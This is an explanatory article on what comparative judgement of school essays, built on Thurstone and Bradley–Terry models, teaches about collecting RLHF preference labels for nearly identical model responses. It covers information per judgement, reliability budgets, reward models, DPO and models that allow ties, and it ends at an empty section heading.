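# What comparative judgement of essays teaches about collecting preference data when responses are nearly alike

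## How essays and model responses are ranked by comparison

In comparative judgement, judges look at two pieces of work at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model turns their answers into a scale. Examination researchers use it mostly for essays and other work that is hard to mark point by point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training the language models behind chatbots, relies on the same kind of judgement. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Both fields use the same statistical model, and both have difficulty with pairs in which neither item is clearly better.

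*Can you find the AI howler?*, a blog post by No More Marking, which runs comparative judgement for schools, describes two pieces of pupils' writing to which AI judges gave scores of 643 and 644. The scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40. A human judge who read both pieces chose the one with 643. The company treats a one-point difference as negligible, so it would be hard to call the human wrong.

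Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two possible chatbot answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and "stop overthinking it". The other opens with sympathy, then suggests one quick practice run and a rest. The advice is almost the same, and the answers differ mainly in tone. Most people in a panic would probably prefer the second. But suppose training has already taught the model to always answer in the second way. Two new samples would both sympathise, suggest a practice run and recommend rest, so a labeller would have only small differences of wording to judge.

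When two essays or model responses are nearly alike, a judge still has to pick one, and someone else has to decide how much weight that pick deserves. Essay researchers have more experience with how much can be learned from such judgements and how to collect them, so it is worth asking which of their answers hold for preference data.

### From Thurstone to the classroom

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people are inconsistent. Show someone the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions and the choice may change. Thurstone's explanation was that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The law connects the proportion of judgements in favour of specimen 1 to the distance between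 the two specimens' scale values, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impression of each specimen fluctuates, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. In the simplest version, Thurstone's Case V, the fluctuations are equal in size and uncorrelated, and the distance is $1.41\,x_{12}$ in units of $\sigma$. If 60% of judgements favour specimen 1, it lies about 0.36 units above specimen 2.

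Thurstone did not let judges answer "equal", and the examples of uses for the method included school work, with scales for handwriting and English composition. The law originally applied to one observer who judges every pair many times. Thurstone extended it to a group in which each person judges a pair once, and thought this safe as long as prejudices for or against some element of the work did not split the group. This condition matters more for chatbot answers, because a taste for warmth or brevity may well divide the labellers. According to Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, if A is only slightly better than B, only a slight majority will favour A. We should therefore expect even careful judges to split almost evenly on such a pair.

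Exam boards in England have used the method since the 1990s to compare standards between examinations. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, date the first proposal to use it in place of marking to 2004. In their own trial 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays on whether "soft engineering" is a better way to manage river floods than "hard engineering". The judges read short statements about what matters in geography, then said which of two essays showed more evidence of it. (The pairing was adaptive, meaning that earlier results decided which essays met next.)

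Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, had 15 experienced examiners judge 100 pairs of essays each, from a set of 150. The essays were written for GCSE English Language, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Software paired the essays at random, and each essay appeared in 20 pairs. Walland and Benton asked the examiners to choose the essay that showed better performance, to trust their instinct, and not to re-mark either essay. They did not have to give reasons, and they could not declare a tie.

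Since 2017, No More Marking has used comparative judgement to assess over 3 million pieces of writing with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes an early trial of language models as judges, with 5,251 pupils from 44 secondary schools. The company now recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers the rest. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces, in which teachers made 133,983 decisions. The AI judges agreed with 83% of them, close to the usual rate of agreement between teachers. Half of the disagreements concerned pairs no more than 15 points apart on the 300-to-700 scale, so a good part of the apparent error in these exercises comes from closely matched pairs.

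### From judgements to a scale

Most comparative judgement today uses a near relative of Thurstone's Case V, the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

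The logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ equals $s_i - s_j$. This difference in true scores is the gap between the two items, measured in logits.

| Gap in logits | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the judge prefers the better item | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

At a gap of 0.1 logits, the better item wins about 525 comparisons in a thousand, only 25 more than by chance. The gap between the essays that scored 643 and 644 is probably smaller still. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, use 2 logits as a realistic standard deviation for true scores in comparative judgement. If No More Marking's scale has that spread, one point is a twentieth of a logit, and the better essay should win about 51% of the time.

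The model differs from Thurstone's only in the shape of the fluctuations. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that normally distributed fluctuations produce Thurstone's curve, and that fluctuations with a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell shape, produce the logistic curve above. Both models assume that a single order underlies the choices. If judges on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

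Software finds the scores at which each essay's expected number of wins equals its actual number. An essay that won 13 of its 20 comparisons gets the score at which the model's probabilities of it winning each one add up to 13, so 13 wins against strong essays give a higher score than 13 against weak ones. An essay that won all 20 would have an infinite score. The usual remedy, according to Hamilton and Tawn, is a small correction that in effect counts 20 wins as 19.7. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts commonly set it at the average essay.

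Comparative judgement can rank essays without comparing every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects any two essays. If one judge has compared A with B and another has compared B with C, the data contain indirect evidence about A and C. Walland and Benton's 150 essays make 11,175 possible pairs, of which the examiners judged 1,500.

The resulting scores are estimates, and other judges would have produced somewhat different ones. Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimated scores that comes from true differences:

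$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Walland and Benton use this definition and take 0.7 as the threshold for good reliability. Reliability depends on how much the items differ as well as on the judging. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of half a logit. If the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits, reliability is 4/4.25, or 0.94. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only half a logit, reliability falls to 0.50, even though the estimated scores are just as precise. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, a guide for newcomers, insist that the items in a study differ from one another, because judges then find the decisions easier and make them more consistently. Essays from a year group of pupils will usually vary enough, but it is much less clear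 that two samples from one language model will.

### The same steps in RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model they are training the "policy" and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Lambert explains that RLHF is one part of a longer process. It comes after training on example answers, and the process now also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

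The first step is to sample two responses to the same prompt and have someone compare them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with a model. At each turn, the workers saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and could indicate how strongly they preferred it. The team discarded the weakest preferences, counted the others equally and kept no ties. The crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers made the same choice only about 63% of the time.

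Next comes the reward model, a model that gives any response a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, set out the usual form. If $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a function $r$ where the essay researcher has a list of scores. The function is usually a language model whose last layer puts out a single number, and training adjusts it until the choices that labellers actually made are as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its responses earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood at the start:

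$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Solving for the reward gives

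$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs by maximising the probability of the observed choices. The reward gap between two responses now depends on how much more the policy has raised the probability of one than of the other, relative to the reference model.

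Either way the policy has changed, and so have its responses, so many teams sample again. Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and put each new version in front of the crowdworkers, who supplied another 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 also worked in weekly rounds, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a scheme with a shorter interval, in which a new policy is trained after every 400 batches of labels. It notes that the benefit of updating grows as the interval shrinks, but so does the cost of retraining. Its own algorithm adjusts the reward model and the policy continually as labels arrive. As RLHF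 data collection improves in this respect, more of its pairs are on-policy, meaning that both responses come from the current policy.

### Where the two activities differ

| | Essays | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A fixed set | New samples each round, from a changing policy |
| Judgements per item | Often about 20 | Usually one |
| Links between pairs | Chains of comparisons join all the essays | Each prompt's pair stands alone |
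| Unknowns | One score per essay | The parameters of a shared function |
| Product | A ranking of these essays | A scoring function or policy that must generalise to new prompts and responses |

Sun and colleagues point out that $N$ responses typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate $N$ separate scores. Fang and colleagues count 160,000 comparisons for 320,000 responses in the dataset from Bai and colleagues' project. If an essay researcher fitted the Bradley–Terry model to such data in the ordinary way, every score would go to plus or minus infinity, because each response has either won or lost its only comparison. The reward model avoids this problem because all responses share its parameters, so a preference for the warmer reply about a presentation also shifts the scores of replies about job interviews. A nearly tied pair that would be a poor guide to its own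 two responses may therefore still improve the reward model, provided the small difference between them is of a kind that recurs elsewhere.

Some preference datasets include repeated judgements of the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines one with four annotators per pair and another, HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. With repeated labels, a researcher can at least see that people disagree about a pair. A researcher with only one label per pair can't see this, or distinguish a pair that everyone finds close from one on which people hold firm but opposite views.

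The first row of the table may matter even more for close pairs. A labeller's decision changes what labellers see in the next round, because training moves the policy towards the responses that won, whereas an examiner's decision leaves the other essays in the pile unchanged. If the new candidates are more alike than the old ones, the labelling itself has reduced the spread in the reliability formula, even if labellers judge as carefully as before. Essay studies can help to estimate how informative judgements are at a given spread, but evidence on how the spread changes from round to round has to come from language models.

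## How many judgements near-tied items need

In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) proposed that exam boards replace marks with comparative judgement and pair scripts of similar quality as early as possible, because those comparisons carry the most information. But Pollitt also warned that a script very close to a grade boundary might need an "enormous amount" of judging to place it on one side or the other, and doubted that the effort would be justified.

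Both statements are correct, because measuring the size of a gap is different from deciding which item is ahead. A hundred judgements of two nearly tied items can show quite precisely how small the gap is without settling which one is ahead.

### The information in one comparison

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is the gap $\Delta$ between two items, and $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers item 1. Let $y$ be 1 if item 1 wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, is

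$$\ell(\Delta) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

When $\Delta$ increases, $p$ increases at the rate $p(1-p)$, and the slope of $\ell$ works out as $y - p$. A win for item 1 gives a slope of $1-p$, which pushes the estimated gap upwards, and a surprising win pushes it further than an expected one. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise,

$$I(\Delta) = p(1-p)$$

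The information from a judgement, $p(1-p)$, reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half, at a gap of zero. It falls slowly at first as the gap widens. Pollitt gives 96% of the maximum when the better script wins 60% of the time, 64% when it wins 80% and 36% when it wins 90%. Pollitt suggested targeting an average gap of about 1 logit, which keeps nearly 80% of the maximum information.

Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, also notes that a script's standard error depends on how many comparisons it is in and how much information each one provides, and that pairs far apart in quality provide less. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which would reveal little about either player's ability.

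After $n$ independent judgements of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the better item wins a judgement. With 100 judgements, the standard error is 0.20 logits if the true gap is 0.1 and 0.31 if the true gap is 2. The smaller gap is measured more precisely, but its standard error is twice the gap itself. A typical 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.5, which includes zero, so it wouldn't establish which item is better. For the larger gap, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.6, entirely above zero.

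### Deciding which of two items is better

Suppose that $n$ judges compare the same two items and we accept the majority's choice. The better item wins $np$ of the judgements on average, with a variance of $np(1-p)$. If $n$ is large, the number of wins roughly follows a normal distribution, and the majority is right 95% of the time when $np$ lies 1.645 standard deviations above $n/2$. Solving for $n$ gives

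$$n = 1.645^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2} \approx \frac{10.8}{\Delta^2} \quad \text{for small gaps}$$

| Gap in logits | Information per judgement | Standard error of the gap after 100 judgements | Judgements for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.21 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.20 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.20 | 1,080 |

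(For a gap of 2 the normal approximation is too rough, so the table uses an exact calculation. At a gap of 1, the exact answer for an odd number of judges is 11.)

When the gap between two essays shrinks from 1 logit to 0.1, each judgement provides about a quarter more information, but deciding which essay is better takes about 100 times as many judgements. Each time the gap halves, the required number roughly quadruples. If the essays that scored 643 and 644 on No More Marking's scale really are 0.05 logits apart, a majority vote would need about 4,300 judgements to have a 95% chance of picking the better one.

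The calculation assumes that judges decide independently and that each has the same probability of choosing the better item. Real judgements can break these assumptions, which matters most for near-ties. Suppose judges favour whichever item they see first by 0.2 logits, and the worse item always comes first. With a true gap of 0.1 logits, the better item would win only 47.5% of the time, so extra judgements would make the wrong verdict more likely. Showing the items in the opposite order to half the judges would remove most of this bias, but a bias towards longer answers would remain.

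Pollitt's solution for exams was to collect more judgements only for scripts whose estimated score, plus or minus one standard error, crossed a grade boundary. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply similar reasoning to labelling response pairs. If the confidence interval for a pair's gap lies wholly above zero, the sign is settled and the pair needs no more labels, however wide the interval. A pair whose interval includes zero still needs labels, even if that interval is much narrower. Zhao and Jun call near-ties informative in the sense that their order remains unknown. Labelling can stop once the standard error is small enough relative to the gap, so their analysis has to assume that no gap is exactly zero, because no amount of labelling could settle an exact tie.

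However, a wrong verdict on a near-tie often does little harm. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) note that the log-likelihoods of the two possible outcomes differ by exactly the size of the gap between the items. Reversing a judgement at a gap of 0.1 therefore barely changes how well the model fits the data, while a reversal at a gap of 3 is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake. They simulated judges who all agreed with human choices 60% of the time but made their errors on different pairs. The rankings were much worse when the errors fell on widely separated items.

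Brocai and Becker then had six language models judge 200 essays by American school pupils, with each pair shown in both orders. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, chose the same essay both times in only 19% of the closest quarter of pairs and 53% of the most widely separated quarter. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 62% and 84%. Yet the two models' rankings matched the human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.67. Gemma's choices on distant pairs were good enough to put the essays in roughly the right order, despite its inconsistency on close pairs.

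This is reassuring for a year group's essays, which include many pairs far apart in quality, but less so for a set in which every pair is close, because there are no easy comparisons to support the ranking. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and people use them to distinguish systems of similar quality.

### A budget for a whole set

Most comparative judgement studies need a good ranking of the whole set rather than a verdict on every pair. To work out how many judgements that takes, we can start with one item and assume we know its opponents' scores. If the items are close, each comparison contributes about 0.25 units of information, so $n$ comparisons contribute about $n/4$ units. The squared standard error of the item's score is then about $4/n$.

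If the items' true scores have a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma$ logits, the reliability formula becomes

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 4/n} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{4R}{(1-R)\,\sigma^2}$$

| Spread in logits | Comparisons per item for reliability of 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 64 | 144 |
| 0.3 | 104 | 178 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 933 | 1,600 | 3,600 |

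Each comparison involves two items, so $K$ items compared $n$ times each need $Kn/2$ judgements in all. For 150 essays, a reliability of 0.8 takes 1,200 judgements at a spread of 1 logit and 120,000 at a spread of 0.1, and no number of judgements can reach it at a spread of zero. With 20 comparisons per essay, as in Walland and Benton's study, reliability would be 0.83 at a spread of 1, 0.56 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.1.

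The formula rests on several approximations. The first, that we know the opponents' scores, introduces fairly little error. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* treats all the scores as unknown, and we can use its result to check the figure of $4/n$.

This 2022 paper shows that if the scores must sum to zero, the variances of the estimates come from the pseudoinverse of the full information matrix, which has no ordinary inverse because the zero point is arbitrary. When every item is compared with every other equally often and all gaps are close to zero, each variance is $(4/n)(1-1/K)^2$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per item and $K$ is the number of items. For 150 items, this is about 1% less than $4/n$. With sparser random pairing, the variance is slightly higher than $4/n$, by about 7% at 16 comparisons per item.

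The formula also relies on a large-sample approximation. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021) prove in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* that the estimated scores in large sets are approximately normal even when judges compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs. But with only a few comparisons per item, $4/n$ is a rough guide.

The assumption that items are close matters more. At a spread of 1 logit, randomly chosen pairs carry about 0.18 units of information on average instead of 0.25, which raises the requirement for a reliability of 0.8 from 16 comparisons per item to about 22. At a spread of 0.5 the requirement rises from 64 to about 71, and at 0.3 or below the correction is under 5%. The table is therefore most accurate for sets of near-tied items. An adaptive scheme could recover some of the lost information in a widely spread set, but it has almost nothing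 to recover when all the pairs are already close. (Even in spread-out sets the gain is not guaranteed: in simulations by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, choosing the most uncertain pairs gave the best rankings at low to moderate noise, but not at the highest noise.)

Essays usually fall at or beyond the end of the table where the fewest comparisons are needed. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, report that estimated scores typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5 logits. These figures include some estimation error, so the true standard deviations are a little smaller. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, take a variance of 1.59 as realistic, which is a standard deviation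 of 1.26 logits. They base this on 135 argumentative texts about having children, written by secondary-school students. For that variance, the formula gives 10 comparisons per text for a reliability of 0.8, or about 15 after correction for the wider gaps, well within the range of published guidelines.

Pollitt estimated that examiners could make about ten comparisons in the time they spend marking one script. Ten is a reasonable start for ordinary essays, but a set with a spread of 0.3 logits would need almost 18 times as many.

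Suppose a researcher samples ten responses to one prompt from a language model and wants to rank them with a reliability of 0.8. If the responses have a spread of 0.3 logits, each needs 178 comparisons, or 890 judgements in total. There are only 45 possible pairs, so judges would have to compare each pair about 20 times. A researcher who needs labels for thousands of prompts is unlikely to do this. But RLHF does not usually require an accurate score for each response in the training data.

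### Near-ties and near-duplicates in a reward model

The simplest kind of reward model describes each response by a list of numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$, and computes the reward as a weighted sum, $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The features might come from the last layer of a language model, and the weights $\eta$ are what the comparisons have to reveal. Liu and colleagues show that fitting this model is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. The gap is $\eta^\top d$, and the information from one comparison is

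$$I(\eta) = p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top$$

The outer product $d\,d^\top$ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries of $d$. As before, $p(1-p)$ is largest when people are evenly split. The information now also depends on the feature difference $d$, which enters twice, so making $d$ ten times smaller divides the information by 100 if $p$ stays the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good comparison needs both an uncertain outcome and a large difference in features.

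*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, warns that labels may become noisy and expensive if the two responses in a pair are too similar. Similar responses may be near-ties, which are equally good for different reasons, or near-duplicates, which have almost the same text. Labellers may split evenly on both, but a reward model can learn far more from near-ties.

Take a model with two features, sympathy and practical detail, and suppose that each has a true weight of 1. One answer to the user worried about a presentation scores one unit higher on sympathy, and the other scores one unit higher on detail. The difference is $d = (1,-1)$, the gap is zero, and the information is

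$$0.25\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

After 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is 0.2. One label on each of 100 prompts would work as well as 100 labels on one pair of answers, provided every pair makes the same trade between sympathy and detail. If the weights are 1 and 0.9, each pair has a gap of 0.1, and finding the larger weight with 95% confidence would again take about 1,080 labels, but they could be spread over 1,080 prompts.

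Suppose each pair instead consists of two nearly identical answers, one of which is a tenth of a unit more sympathetic and a tenth of a unit less detailed. The gap is still zero and labellers still split evenly, but $d$ is now $(0.1,-0.1)$, so each label carries a hundredth of the information. The standard error after 100 labels is 2 instead of 0.2, and matching the information from 100 labels of the near-ties would take 10,000 labels of the near-duplicates.

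If labellers split evenly on a near-tie between a more sympathetic answer and a more detailed one, that suggests the two qualities have equal weights, but both weights could be 1, 0 or −1. To find out whether people want these qualities at all, we need other pairs, such as ones in which the same answer is a unit better on both. If both weights are 1, the gap is 2 logits, and labellers should prefer the better answer 88% of the time. Combining 100 labels of such pairs with 100 labels of near-ties gives each weight a standard error of about 0.18. Replacing the near-ties with near-duplicates raises the standard error to about 1.0, as large as the weights themselves.

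If every pair in a dataset were an exact tie, multiplying all of a reward model's weights by the same number would leave its predictions unchanged, at 50% for each pair. The model therefore needs some pairs with a clear winner to learn how strongly people feel about the features, as well as near-ties to learn how they trade one feature against another. The best mix has to be found by experiment.

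Similar wording does not always mean similar quality. Two medical answers may be identical except for a missing "not", and labellers would agree almost unanimously on which is better. If the model's features reflect the missing word, $d$ is large in at least one direction and the pair can be quite informative. Two differently worded answers may also have almost the same features, and the model cannot learn much from comparing them. The relevant distance is between the features, and a count of shared words is only a rough substitute for it.

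Thurstone's original law allows for something similar with essays, through the correlation $r$ between a judge's impressions of the two essays, which most later work sets to zero. If two copies of an essay differ by one spelling mistake, $r$ is probably high, because whatever a judge likes or dislikes about one copy applies to the other. Suppose the better copy is ahead by a tenth of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the impressions. It would win about 53% of comparisons with $r = 0$, but about 69% with $r = 0.98$, because the fluctuations in the two impressions largely cancel. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives each essay a single score and cannot represent this effect, so the budget table may be too pessimistic for near-duplicates with a small but plain difference.

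The information matrix for a reward model is also only an approximation, because real reward models learn their features during training and the true weights are unknown, so the calculation has to use estimated probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks. Still, the two-feature example suggests why labellers' agreement alone is a poor guide to the value of on-policy pairs. Labellers could split evenly because the answers trade one quality against another or because the answers barely differ, and telling these cases apart requires examining the responses or their features as well as the labels.

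## Recording a judgement when neither item is clearly better

Suppose a labeller sees two more replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation. Both sympathise and suggest one practice run, and the labeller has no preference. Depending on the labelling form, the labeller may have to pick one anyway, be able to record a tie, or have to rate how much better the preferred reply is. One arbitrary choice has little effect on an essay's score when the essay is compared 20 times, but a pair of model responses usually gets a single label.

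### Why essay judges have to choose

Essay assessments usually require judges to pick a winner. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues (2025) report in *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays* that these assessments often use the simplest form of the Bradley–Terry model, which does not allow ties. Forcing a choice keeps the task simple and stops judges from using ties to avoid hard decisions. It adds noise, but it needn't bias the ranking, because arbitrary wins and losses between equal essays roughly cancel over many comparisons.

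Judges nearly always reach a decision. *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (Van Daal et al., 2017) reports that only 5 of 1,229 comparisons of essays on having children, and 14 of 918 on organ donation, ended without one. These were removed.

After each comparison, the judges rated its difficulty from 1 to 7. About a fifth of their decisions went against the final ranking. Among decisions that agreed with it, closer pairs felt harder. When the distance between the essays grew by one standard deviation, difficulty fell by 0.34 standard deviations in the first set and 0.52 in the second. Decisions that went against the ranking felt hard at any distance. Judges therefore seem to have some sense of when they are going wrong, which a forced choice does not record.

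Distance and agreement with the ranking explained only 9% to 15% of the variation in difficulty, though. De Vrindt and colleagues suggest this is partly because a well-structured essay with many spelling mistakes may be hard to compare with a badly structured one with few, even if their overall quality differs.

Gijsen and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing* (2021), used closer pairs, with gaps of 0.16 to 1.39 logits and an average of 0.73. The teachers' choices matched an earlier ranking 63% of the time, close to the roughly 67% that the Bradley–Terry model predicts at the average gap. Pupil dilation, which increases with mental effort, was greater on closer pairs when the decision was accurate, but the effect was tiny (0.017 standard deviations per standard deviation of distance).

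De Vrindt and colleagues also write that close pairs take longer to judge. This is plausible, but the two studies they cite, both discussed above, measured felt difficulty and pupil size rather than time.

Judges may also fall back on features that should not count. The editorial *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* (Van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Chambers and Cunningham in which handwriting and missing responses influenced the judges. The experiment does not establish that judges rely on handwriting more when essays are close in quality, but even a constant bias matters more for close essays. If neat handwriting adds 0.3 logits to the worse essay, the better essay's chance of winning falls only from 88% to 85% at a gap of 2 logits, but from 52% to 45% at a gap of 0.1.

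### Two models that allow ties

Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties as a third answer. Rao and Kupper published one of the two best-known versions in 1967, and Davidson published the other in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge needs to perceive a large enough difference before stating a preference. If the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$, the judge declares a tie. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$ and a true gap of $\Delta$ between items 1 and 2,

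$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta^2-1}{(1+\theta e^{-\Delta})(1+\theta e^{\Delta})}$$

Davidson started instead from the odds. Among comparisons that do not end in a tie, the odds that item 1 wins should still be $e^{\Delta}$, as in the ordinary model. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

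$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}$$

Two equal items ($\Delta = 0$) tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$ under Rao–Kupper and $\nu/(1+\nu)$ under Davidson. Chen and colleagues assume that equal items tie half the time, so they set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$. Rao–Kupper with $\theta = 1$ and Davidson with $\nu = 0$ allow no ties, and both reduce to Bradley–Terry.

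| Gap in logits | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie probability, Rao–Kupper ($\theta = 3$) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tie probability, Davidson ($\nu = 1$) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

If an analyst drops the ties and fits Bradley–Terry to the remaining comparisons, the effect on the estimated gaps depends on which model describes the ties. Under Davidson's model, the estimates are still right on average. Under Rao–Kupper, they are too large because the remaining comparisons are the ones in which the judge perceived a big difference. With $\theta = 3$, for example, a true gap of 1 logit is estimated as 1.47.

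Forcing a choice may have the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that labellers follow the Rao–Kupper model and toss a coin when they would have preferred to declare a tie. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model then underestimates every gap, even with unlimited data. Their formula implies that small gaps are multiplied by $4\theta/(\theta+1)^2$, where $\theta$ is the Rao–Kupper tie parameter. At $\theta = 5$, the value that worked best in their experiments, a gap of 0.2 logits would be estimated as 0.11. Wide gaps lose proportionally less, because the error at this $\theta$ never exceeds 0.96 logits.

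The result depends on labellers breaking ties at random, as if by a coin flip. A labeller who would have declared a tie may still have a faint impression that one response is better. If the labeller follows that impression when forced to choose, the Rao–Kupper model reduces to Bradley–Terry and the gaps do not shrink. Whether labellers choose at random or follow their impression also affects how much information each label provides. The next table gives the Fisher information about the gap from one judgement under the Rao–Kupper model with $\theta = 3$.

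| What the judge reports | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A forced choice, with a coin toss when undecided | 0.141 | 0.110 |
| A forced choice that follows the faintest impression | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| A win, a loss or a tie | 0.281 | 0.208 |
| The exact size of the perceived difference | 0.333 | 0.333 |

For equal items, allowing ties doubles the information if judges would otherwise choose at random, but adds only an eighth if they would otherwise report their faint impressions. At a gap of 2 logits, allowing ties roughly doubles the information in either case, because not declaring a tie is evidence that the gap is wide. These figures assume that the threshold for declaring a tie is known and the same for every judge, so they overstate the information gained from more detailed answers.

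### Asking how much better

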